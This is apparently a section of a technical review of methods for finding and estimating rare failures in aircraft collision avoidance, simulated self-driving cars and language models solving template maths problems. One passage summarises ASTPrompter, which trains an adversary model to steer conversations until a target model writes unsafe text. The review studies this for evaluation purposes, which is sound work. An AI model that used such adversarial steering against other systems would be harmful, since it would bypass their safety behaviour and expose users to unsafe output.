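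A separate search used three aircraft that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. It found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. One type of near collision exposed a fault in the coordination between aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs to set which aircraft climbs and which descends. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the other two fly around it, but in these encounters all three received conflicting messages. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem, and the developers of both systems were working on it.

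The search, which controlled the pilots, found a near collision from 18% of starting positions. Like the hit rates for knowledge holes, this figure isn't an estimate of how often failures occur.

The likelihoods attached to the failures are just as easy to misread. The value Lee and colleagues give one near collision, 5.3 × 10^-18, is a probability density, so its size depends on the units. Expressing a vertical speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second divides the density by 60 at every step, although the encounter is no less likely. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that such values can make a system look exceptionally safe. They conclude that adaptive stress testing "cannot generate valid failure probabilities", because the density at one path leaves out all the similar paths around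 it. A sequence of tokens has an actual probability, so units are not a problem for text, but the probability of a single prompt still leaves out every paraphrase of it.

### Where the new system fails and the old one does not

A developer who replaces TCAS with ACAS X also wants to know whether the new system fails in cases the old one would have handled. Testing for capability damage involves the same comparison, where TCAS corresponds to the base model and ACAS X to the modified one.

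Average safety cannot show whether ACAS X fails in encounters that TCAS would have handled safely. Lee and colleagues quote results from about 75 million simulated encounters, in which the rate of near collisions was 436 per million with TCAS and 363 per million with ACAS X. As with average accuracy, the difference of 73 per million may hide losses. Per million encounters, ACAS X could have prevented 73 of the near collisions that occurred with TCAS and added none, or prevented 273 and added 200.

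Running both systems on random encounters would separate the two groups, but collecting many new failures would take a huge number of runs. One could also stress-test the new system alone and replay each failure on the old one. Lee and colleagues point out that this search ignores the old system's behaviour. The search for knowledge holes had the same weakness.

Their alternative, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with the old. The simulators are otherwise identical, and both receive the same seed at every step. The reward combines the two outcomes. In the table, R is the bonus for a failure, and d(new) and d(old) are the miss distances. The last column gives the corresponding case for a changed language model.

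| New system | Old system | Reward at the end | After a model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collision | Safe | R + d(old) | Capability damage |
| Near collision | Near collision | 0 | Both models wrong |
| Safe | Safe | d(old) − d(new) | Both models right |
| Safe | Near collision | −R − d(new) | An answer gained |

The search also collects the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators. The third row provides much of the search's guidance. While both systems are still safe, the reward rises when the new system comes closer to a collision than the old one does, so the search can move towards a difference before it has found one. An equivalent search over prompts could use the gap between the grades of the two models' answers. The judge would need a finer scale than right or wrong, because two answers marked "right" give a gap of zero.

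The formula keeps rewarding a larger d(old) even after the new system has failed and the old one has not. If distances are in feet and the terms have no weights, 100 extra feet of separation in the old system's run count as much as making the path e^100 (about 10^43) times more likely. The search may therefore return the failure with the largest difference between the two systems rather than the most probable one. Limiting the reward for d(old) would reduce this effect.

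The shared seeds also keep the two runs comparable only until the systems issue different advisories. Up to then, the pilots make the same manoeuvres in both simulators. Afterwards, the situations diverge, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Language models are simpler to compare if each answers a single prompt with greedy decoding, because both receive the same input. In a conversation, their inputs can diverge too, because the user's next message depends on the model's previous answer.

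Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They ran 3,000 iterations per encounter, or 8.1 million in total, each with two simulations. They kept the ten best paths from every encounter, or 27,000 in total. Only 28 of these paths, from 10 encounters, contained a near collision.

When they reversed the roles and searched for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided, they found 39 paths from 22 encounters. They describe this as 39% more near collisions with TCAS and find it reassuring that the direction agrees with random sampling. Paths from the same encounter are often similar, so it is better to compare the encounter counts, 10 and 22. These favour ACAS X more strongly, but the counts are so small that the difference is only about two standard errors. Both counts also depend on how well the search worked for each system, so their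 ratio doesn't estimate the ratio of the two failure probabilities.

The individual failures are more informative than the counts. In one, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised the pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened the advisory in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the TCAS version of the encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In another failure, one aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the near collision by alerting the pilots earlier than ACAS X did.

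ACAS X is designed to alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts. In about 293,000 simulated encounters, its alert rate was 52% lower than that of TCAS. The differential search found that alerting later leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The reversed search found a weakness in TCAS, which sometimes instructed pilots to change direction just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. In one run, the aircraft crossed three times before the near collision.

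Lee and colleagues judged all the ACAS X failures from the differential search to be operationally rare. They based this on examining the scenarios, because the likelihood in the reward covers only what happens after the starting position, and one of those positions may not be reachable in normal flight. A search for prompts that expose damage would have the same problem if it began from unusual seed questions and measured only how natural the changes to them were.

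Besides stress testing, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft went through two major flight tests during development and a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Adaptive stress testing often finds failures from which the developer learns little. In two of Koren and colleagues' three crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Only the third revealed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they stepped into the road.

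Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, studied the problem in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They set the search to return 25 failures, and all 25 were of one type, in which the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it. They tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments.

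One change is to count a collision as a failure only if the car was at fault. The car is at fault if it breaks the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which specify safe distances and the proper response to danger, in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. For a run without such a failure, the reward is now based on the fraction of time steps in which the car behaved improperly, instead of the distance between car and pedestrian. In a scenario with one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car had behaved properly. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time in most collisions. In one, sensor noise caused the car not to stop at all for a pedestrian in front of it.

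The other change rewards variety. The search receives a bonus for each failure in proportion to its average distance from the failures already found, where distance compares the routes of the cars and pedestrians. With the same number of iterations, this changed the results for the two cars and two pedestrians as follows:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
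| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Most of the failures were still the pedestrian's doing, so variety alone does not remove the unavoidable ones.

The differential form filters out many unavoidable failures by itself. If the old system got through the encounter safely, the failure was avoidable, at least until the two simulations diverged. Similarly, a question that the base model answers well must be answerable. A differential search still needs a defence against repetition, as the 28 paths from 10 encounters show. For text, the distance between two failures would have to measure difference in meaning. Otherwise, a hundred rewordings of one question the model can no longer answer well would count as a hundred separate failures.

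More computing time does not reduce repetition because, as Lipkis and Agogino explain, with enough training the best paths all become small variations of the most probable one. They instead train a policy that works from many starting positions, so it can learn several kinds of failure. They then use the policy as the centre of a proposal distribution for importance sampling, which does produce a probability. On a toy model of an aircraft landing in gusts, the estimate was 3.3 × 10^-13, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10^-13, and the true value was 4.0 × 10^-13. The test was easy, with ten time steps, an aircraft that never corrects its course and two symmetrical ways to fail. Lipkis and Agogino report that a partly trained policy consistently underestimates the probability.

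### Language models under stress tests

Researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to language models, but their searches test one model at a time, so they do not look for damage caused by changing a model. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested models that drive a simulated car. The model reads a description of the traffic and chooses one of five actions, such as merging left or slowing down. The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes the prompt. It can remove a sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, drop the worked examples or switch between a cautious and an aggressive driving style. These changes allow 240 different prompt settings.

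For each setting it visits, the search collects five answers from the model. In most experiments, it receives a reward when a change makes these answers disagree more. Chakraborty and colleagues ran it on 20 traffic situations and measured the share of settings that led to more than two different actions. In the most thorough searches, this share was about 60% for Llama 3.2 3B, 52% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen 3.0 8B.

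A smaller search over about 60 of the 240 settings found similar shares of disagreement, 61–63% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as a sign that a partial search is efficient. It also suggests that the guidance achieved little, because a search steered towards disagreement should find a higher share of it in a small sample than exists in the whole space. Disagreement was common enough for random sampling to find it easily.

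These shares don't measure the probability of failure on the road. Disagreement is only a proxy for a bad decision, although one version of the search used the driving simulator's own reward. The method also drops the likelihood term that defines adaptive stress testing, so losing a sensor counts the same no matter how rarely that sensor fails. There are only 240 settings, so a developer who knew how often each occurs could test them all and calculate a weighted average.

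*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the likelihood term. It trained one language model, the adversary, to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that lead a second, unchanged model to write unsafe text. The reward adds the unsafety score from a classifier, Llama Guard, to the average log-probability per token that the unchanged model assigns to the adversary's text. The reference distribution is therefore the unchanged model's own distribution over how the conversation continues.

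In attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best of the other methods. Hardy and colleagues state that the attack barely changes how probable the text is. The average log-probability per token was −3.67 for the adversary and −3.07 for an untrained copy of Llama. But over a continuation of 20 tokens, that gap makes the text e^12, or about 160,000, times less probable. The original method sums over all steps, whereas Hardy and colleagues average per token, so a long continuation can get the same reward as a short one that is far more likely to occur.

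The 39% is the hit rate of a trained adversary. When the untrained copy of Llama wrote the continuations instead, 2.6% of the replies were unsafe. That figure, unlike the 39%, is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of a failure probability, for text that Llama would write in such conversations and with Llama Guard as the judge. Both the adversary and the untrained copy assign a probability to every token, so importance sampling could use the adversary's continuations to estimate the same probability. This is hardly necessary at 2.6%, but it could help with a failure so rare that the untrained copy never triggers it.

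## Simulated driving: estimating the probability of a crash

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but doesn't estimate the probability of failure. Developers of self-driving cars need that probability too, because no car can avoid every crash that another driver causes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated how often a simulated car comes dangerously close to a collision in ordinary highway traffic.

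### A distribution over traffic

The reference distribution comes from recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Several neural networks learned to imitate the recorded drivers, and a normal distribution was fitted to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. Each simulation draws about 500 continuous numbers. They set these weights, which determine how the other drivers behave, and the starting position, angle and speed of every vehicle. The car under test then drives about 2 km among five other vehicles.

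The graded score is based on the time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The score of a run is its lowest time to collision, and a run counts as a failure if its score is below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

O'Kelly and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car, so the score stays above zero even in a crash. Two of their example videos have the same score, 0.23 seconds, but only one shows a crash. The failure probability therefore only approximates the probability of a crash. Measuring from the centre also means that many of the failures are sideswipes, because a car's sides are nearer to its centre than its bumpers are.

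### Weights that restore the true rate

At the strictest threshold, roughly one run in 80,000 produced a failure. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 8 million runs to estimate that rate to within 10%. Importance sampling makes dangerous traffic more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for this change.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, and that the test car crashes whenever this happens and never otherwise. The proposal distribution q makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs. In 1,000 runs, the expected results are:

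| Outcome | Reference probability P | Proposal probability q | Weight P/q | Runs | Total weight of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, crash | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 1 |
| No hard braking, no crash | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

Dividing the total weight of the crashes by the 1,000 runs gives 0.001, the true rate. This is the same calculation that would recover a damage rate from searched prompts, with D(x) = 1 now marking a failure on the road. It works because the proposal generates scenario x with probability q(x), so the expected contribution of each run is

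Σ q(x) × D(x) × P(x)/q(x) = Σ D(x) × P(x) = p.

The q cancels for any proposal in which q(x) is above zero for every failure that can occur under P. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities.

The choice of proposal affects only how much the estimate varies. In the braking example, the relative error is 1/√n, so 100 runs give an error of 10%. Monte Carlo sampling needs about 100,000 runs for the same error. An even better proposal would generate only failures, each in proportion to its probability under P. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal would require already knowing p and every failure, so the practical aim is to approximate it.

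### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approaches this target in rounds. O'Kelly and colleagues chose a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as the average value of each network weight. Their algorithm starts with the reference distribution and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 5,000 scenarios from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous 1% of the runs fall below. If this is already stricter than the real threshold, use the real one.
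3. Give each run below the threshold its weight P/q.
4. Find the parameters under which these weighted runs are most probable, and move the proposal most of the way towards them.

If the proposal is a normal distribution, step 4 moves its average towards the weighted average of the dangerous runs. The new proposal produces more dangerous traffic, so the temporary threshold usually becomes stricter in the next round. After the last round, the researchers draw a fresh sample from the best proposal and use that sample to calculate the weighted estimate.

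Under the fitted proposal, other vehicles boxed in the test car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues let the average of each network weight shift by at most 0.01. Larger shifts could have produced drivers unlike any human. They could also have made the importance weights unstable, because each importance weight is a product over hundreds of inputs. This instability gets worse with long texts.

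The table shows their estimates for a car that senses its surroundings with lidar, in failures per million runs, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
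| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Across their experiments, O'Kelly and colleagues report finding 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with Monte Carlo sampling. This table shows a smaller gain in precision, which disappears at 0.20 seconds, where failures are less rare.

The 100,000 runs also exclude the 500,000 used to fit the proposal, in 100 rounds of 5,000. For a single estimate, Monte Carlo sampling would have been better, because with all 600,000 runs its standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling.

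A shorter fit can still give a more precise estimate than Monte Carlo sampling. A second test car steered by camera images, which made each simulation about 15 times slower, so the researchers used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs for the fit. Another 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 failures per million at a threshold of 0.22 seconds. Monte Carlo sampling with all 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 29 per million at that rate.

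### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no family of proposals. It writes the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities. To have a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, a run must first fall below 4 seconds, then below 2, and so on. The adaptive version chooses these thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N scenarios from the reference distribution, simulate them and sort them by score.
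2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the runs fall below, for example the most dangerous tenth.
3. Discard the other runs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy by a Markov chain, a sequence of small random changes. Accept or reject each change by a rule that favours scenarios more probable under P, and reject any change that takes the score back above the threshold.
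5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure level, and multiply the shares.

Suppose that N is 1,000. In each of three rounds, the most dangerous tenth survives, and in the fourth, 400 of the 1,000 runs are failures. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

With one move per copy, splitting takes about 4,000 simulations. Its relative error would be about 17% if the runs in each round were independent, but the real error is larger because copies of the same survivor remain similar unless the Markov chain moves them far apart. Monte Carlo sampling with 4,000 runs would produce 1.6 failures on average and have a relative error of 79%. The advantage of splitting increases as failures become rarer, because estimating the probability of a failure ten times rarer takes only one more round.

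Structural engineers use the same idea under the name subset simulation.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI. It steers and controls speed on highways while a human supervises. Each simulation lasted up to ten seconds and depended on 426 numbers describing the weather and the other vehicles' positions, speeds and driving style. The splitting algorithm needed only each run's score and no information about how OpenPilot works internally.

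A time to collision below 0.1 seconds occurred in about one run in 10,000. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so the rate is about one failure per 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues compared the result with about 160,000 ordinary random runs, in which roughly 16 failures would be expected.

For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of Monte Carlo runs. For events more common than one in 1,000, Monte Carlo sampling was more efficient. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network to generate scenarios like the failures that splitting had found, and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. This combination reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with Monte Carlo sampling, even counting the runs used for splitting.

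The failures fell into four groups, each combining direct sunlight or rain with a small or large speed difference between the vehicles. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate of that position had shifted too far forward. The planning software did not allow enough for the uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into the car ahead.

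The rate of one crash per 1,250 miles applies to the simulated conditions. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and no driver to take over. A single network controlled all five other vehicles in a run, so the distribution does not include one reckless driver among four ordinary ones. The weather formula produces rain in about 42% of runs, more than most drivers experience.

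If the researchers have kept every run, they can correct the share of rainy runs without new simulations. For a region where it rains 10% of the time, they would multiply the weight of each rainy run by 10/42 and of each dry run by 90/58. They cannot correct for missing radar this way, because radar changes what the car does.

### Traffic rules as the score

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) derives the score from traffic rules written in temporal logic. The simulated car changes lanes to avoid an obstacle, and the only randomness is in how its lidar system detects other vehicles. The algorithm copies a surviving run up to the moment it crosses the threshold and simulates the rest again with new detection errors, instead of using a Markov chain.

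| Rule | 100,000 random runs | Splitting | Importance sampling with the cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10^-3 | 8.8 × 10^-3 | 7.1 × 10^-6 |
| Avoid unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 1.5 × 10^-3 | 7.6 × 10^-22 |
| Don't impede traffic | 3.6 × 10^-3 | 4.7 × 10^-3 | 4.4 × 10^-18 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 3.5 × 10^-4 | 0 |

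Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values for the first three rules. It started with 250 runs and discarded 25 per round, so reaching a probability of 0.002 took about 60 rounds and 1,500 partial simulations. For the rarest rule, its estimate was seven times the reference value, which is itself uncertain because it rests on about five violations. With a poor choice of how many runs to discard, every run sometimes ended up with the same score on the rarest rule, and the algorithm could not continue.

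Importance sampling failed on all four rules. On the third, the number of violations rose as the proposal was trained, while the estimated probability fell. The proposal had shifted towards detection errors that cause violations but almost never occur, so a rising number of violations is not evidence that an estimate is improving.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car sideways, and the strength of the gust follows a normal distribution. The car crashes if the gust is at least 4 standard deviations to the right or at least 3 to the left. The probability of a crash is 0.00003 on the right and 0.00135 on the left, or 0.00138 in total.

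An engineer who knows only about crashes on the right uses a proposal centred on gusts of 4 standard deviations in that direction. About half of the simulated gusts now cause a crash. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.00003 with an apparent relative error of 2%, but the true probability is 44 times higher. The proposal produces a crash on the left only about once in 800 billion runs, because those crashes are 7 standard deviations from its centre.

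The weighted estimate is still correct on average. A sampled crash on the left would have a weight of around 500 million, so these rare crashes would eventually bring the average up to the true value. But a sample of any practical size contains none of them. The engineer calculates the apparent error from the same sample, so that error doesn't account for the missing crashes.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that in such two-sided cases the true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the sample very probably stays modest. They also tested a problem with two random inputs and two separate regions of failure. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although the error calculated from the sample was mostly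 below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions gave an accurate estimate, but an engineer would have to know to include the second one.

Splitting's estimate was 30% to 40% too low on the same problem. Splitting can miss a type of failure if the scenarios leading to it look safe in the early rounds, because the algorithm discards those scenarios and the small random changes in later rounds may never produce them again.

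The driving estimates of O'Kelly and colleagues may have a mild form of this problem. At 0.19 seconds, importance sampling gave a rate 19% below that of the long Monte Carlo run, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-steered car, importance sampling gave lower rates than Monte Carlo sampling at all four thresholds, once by a similar margin. This could still be chance, because the thresholds share many runs, but missing a kind of failure would also lower the estimates.

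Drawing some of the runs from the reference distribution P is a partial safeguard. If a tenth of the runs come from P, no weight can exceed 10. In the gust example, 1,000 of the 10,000 runs would then be ordinary random gusts, and on average 1.35 of them would cause a crash on the left. Each such crash would add about 0.001 to an estimate of 0.00003, which an engineer would notice. But if those 1,000 runs contain no new kind of failure, the missed kinds could still have a total probability as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three.

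*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such guarantees, requires a limit on the weights, and the engineer's original proposal has none. If no weight can exceed 10, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate from 10,000 runs is within 0.14 of the true probability. Inequalities that also use the variance can give a tighter guarantee, but if the runs miss a region where crashes occur, the variance estimated from them can be too low.

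### An upper estimate with a guarantee

Arief and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. They assume that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario at least as extreme in every input also causes one.

This assumption makes each safe test much more informative. If a car stays safe when the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the road has 30% less grip than usual, it must also stay safe under every combination of gentler braking and better grip. Together, the tests rule out a large region, and the method counts everything outside it as a potential failure. The remaining region contains every real failure, including kinds nobody has seen, so its probability is at least p.

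The boundary of the region has many corners, which makes importance sampling slow. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that counts an untested scenario as safe only if a safe test has ruled out a crash there. An optimiser searches the region for its dominating points, each of which is the most probable scenario in its part of the region. The final proposal is a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, so it covers every part of the region. The estimate is then unlikely to be below the true probability by more than a chosen margin. If the early tests were poor, the upper bound is too high but still valid.

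They tested the method on a simulation of one car following another, in which the lead car randomly changes its acceleration 15 times in a minute. The corners of the original boundary required 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network. To test whether the crash rate is below 10^-8, they report using 1,000 runs to get an upper estimate with a relative error of around 1%. The runs took about 400 seconds, whereas Monte Carlo sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

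The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Danger really does increase in a consistent direction. Arief and colleagues describe the car-following test as only close to meeting this condition, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their own driving example. Aircraft encounters can violate it badly, because a faster climb may carry an aircraft clear of a collision.
- The engineer knows the distribution of the inputs, and it is normal. The longer version of the work, by Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, extends the method to other distributions in which extreme values quickly become rare.
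- The label of each test is correct. One crash wrongly labelled as safe would exclude a whole region of possible failures.

### Newer proposals

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a small neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance based on the system's current state, so the proposal can change during a run. For a pendulum that a controller is trying to keep upright, the network learns to favor pushes in the direction the pendulum is already leaning, which produces falls to both sides. A version of the cross-entropy method that ignored the state produced falls to only one side, and its estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low.

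The tests covered four systems, including a car at a crosswalk and an F-16 fighter that has to pull up before hitting the ground. The number of random inputs per run ranged from 20 to 1,200, and the failure probabilities ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the method's average error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for Monte Carlo sampling. The reference values came from 10 million random runs, so they are uncertain by 4% to 7%.

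When each simulation is very slow, a surrogate model can replace most of the runs. Moss and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts whether the runway detector will fail for any combination of glide slope and distance, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm chooses new tests where the model's predictions are uncertain, where it places the boundary between success and failure, and where it predicts that failure is likely. It then calculates the failure probability from the model's predictions on a 500 × 500 grid. The method needs only yes-or-no results, not a graded score. But a grid with 500 values per input would need about 3 × 10^40 points for the 15 inputs of the car-following test, and Moss and colleagues recommend other proposals for problems with more inputs.

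*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to handle several failure regions.

The most recent driving test shows how hard it can be to find crashes in a good commercial system. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in front of it. The researchers added random errors to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs, while a simple driving model used for comparison crashed in 40%.

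Adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes all followed a similar pattern. A diffusion model, which learns to generate error patterns from the most dangerous ones so far, caused only nine crashes in 300 runs. These were more varied and far more probable: the average log-likelihood of the errors was about −1,490, compared with −2,870 for stress testing. With a gap that large, the crashes from stress testing would add almost nothing to an estimate of the failure probability. Five of the nine crashes were the planner's fault, and in the other four the truck could not have braked hard enough.

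Warner and colleagues do not calculate a failure probability, despite the paper's title. The 2,000 random runs give an upper limit of 0.15% on this probability by the rule of three. That limit applies to a distribution based on the largest errors a sensor specification would permit, so a real truck with better sensors should crash less often.

### What a driving simulator provides

These methods rely on features of driving tests that other applications may lack:

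- **Continuous inputs, and not too many of them.** A small change in another car's speed usually changes the score only a little, so a Markov chain can approach a failure in small steps and the cross-entropy method can shift an average towards it. The number of inputs is still a problem. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing driving systems, engineers from industry report that they already use methods like subset simulation, but name scenarios with many dimensions as a key limitation.
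- **A model of traffic.** It supplies both the random scenarios and the probabilities needed for the weights. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that building an accurate one is difficult. They argue that a search can still find dangerous scenarios when the model, and with it the estimated probability, is wrong.
- **A graded score.** Both splitting and the cross-entropy method need one, such as time to collision, to set their temporary thresholds. Moss and colleagues managed without one, but with only two inputs.

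## Maths problems built from templates: estimating rates of wrong answers

Like a driving simulator, and unlike ordinary text, a problem template has a limited number of inputs and a stated probability for each case. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used problems built from templates to estimate how often three small language models get school maths wrong. They applied the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues had used on simulated traffic. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000.

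### Templates as a reference distribution

GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned some of them into templates, in which a program fills slots with names and numbers close to those in the original problem. Kim and colleagues built nine such templates with wider ranges, so each produces about 100,000 problems.

In the harvest template, a farmer harvests a field every few months, and the question is how many fruits he can harvest in a year. The size of the field has 9 possible values and the number of fruits per hectare has 60. The farmer's name, the fruit, the unit of land and the months between harvests also vary.

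The reference distribution P is uniform, so each problem has probability 1 divided by the number of possible combinations. A formula in the template gives the right answer, so a short program can act as the judge.

Because these models sample their answers, Kim and colleagues define failure by majority vote. The model answers each problem K times, with K between 4 and 24, and it fails if the most common answer is wrong or there is a tie. Voting removes most occasional mistakes and leaves the problems that the model usually gets wrong. A user who asks only once still sees those occasional mistakes, so the failure rate for single answers is usually higher.

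### Wrong answers cluster on a few slot values

Kim and colleagues ran each model on every problem in a template and sorted the failures by slot value. In three examples, a single value accounted for most of them:

| Model | Template and slot value | Share of problems | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water: 1 part water | 7% | 86% | Converts cups to teaspoons |
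| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling balls: 2/7 are blue | 3% | 82% | 84 × 2/7 = 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvest: 35 units of land | 11% | 81% | 35 × 43 = 1,495 |

Names and places made little difference. Nobody has explained why these particular numbers lead to wrong answers, though the sugar template oddly adds teaspoons of sugar and cups of water into one total, which may prompt a model to convert units.

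Failures clustered more strongly with more votes. Kim and colleagues measured the clustering by the total variation distance between the distribution of failures and a uniform distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance is largest, at 1 − 1/m, when all failures fall on a single one of m values. For Gemini's harvest problems, it reached this maximum for both the 9 field sizes (0.889) and the 60 fruit counts (0.983), so every remaining failure involved 35 × 43. That product appears in one problem out of 540, and the failure rate for the whole template was 0.0953%, so the vote failed about half the time when the product came up.

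Failures can also depend on how two slots relate. One template asks how many eggs will not fit on a given number of tables. gpt-oss often divides the number of eggs by the number each table holds and gives the remainder. With 57 eggs and 7 tables that hold 7 each, it answers 1, but the correct answer is 8. The shortcut gives the right answer whenever fewer eggs are left over than one table can hold.

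### Fitting the proposal slot by slot

The proposal has a separate list of probabilities for each slot and draws the slots independently. It starts out uniform, and the algorithm adjusts it in ten rounds:

1. Draw between 500 and 100,000 problems from the current proposal and hold a vote on each.
2. Give each failure the weight P/q.
3. For each slot, calculate what share of the failures' total weight falls on each value.
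4. Set the new probability of each value to 90% of its old probability plus 10% of this share.

Sampling each slot independently works well when failures cluster on single values. In the harvest template, the failures involve a field size of 35 and a fruit count of 43, so making each number more common also makes the pair more common. If all ten rounds find failures, the uniform starting distribution still makes up 0.9^10, or 35%, of each slot's distribution. The probability of a field size of 35 is then 0.65 + 0.35/9 = 0.69, and that of a fruit count of 43 is 0.65 + 0.35/60 = 0.66. The pair comes up in 45% of draws instead of one in 540.

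Sampling the slots independently would work much less well if each of the nine field sizes caused failures with a different fruit count. All field sizes would then be equally common among the failures, so the algorithm could learn nothing from that slot. Favouring the nine fruit counts involved in failures would make failures about 7 times as common, while drawing the two numbers as a pair could make them 60 times as common.

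Before the final estimate, Kim and colleagues mix the reference distribution back in:

q = (1 − λ) × fitted proposal + λ × P, with λ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

As in the gust example, this step limits the weights, here to at most 1/λ. A value that never appears among the failures keeps 35% of its original probability. Without the limit, a problem with such values in all six slots of the harvest template would have a weight of about 550, and one failure on it could dominate the estimate.

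The algorithm has no graded score like the time to collision in the driving tests, so if a round finds no failures, the proposal does not change. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a round of 10,000 problems has a 90% chance of finding no failures, and all ten rounds together have a 37% chance of finding none. The votes could supply a graded score, because a problem with 5 wrong answers out of 16 is closer to failure than one with none, but Kim and colleagues did not use them this way.

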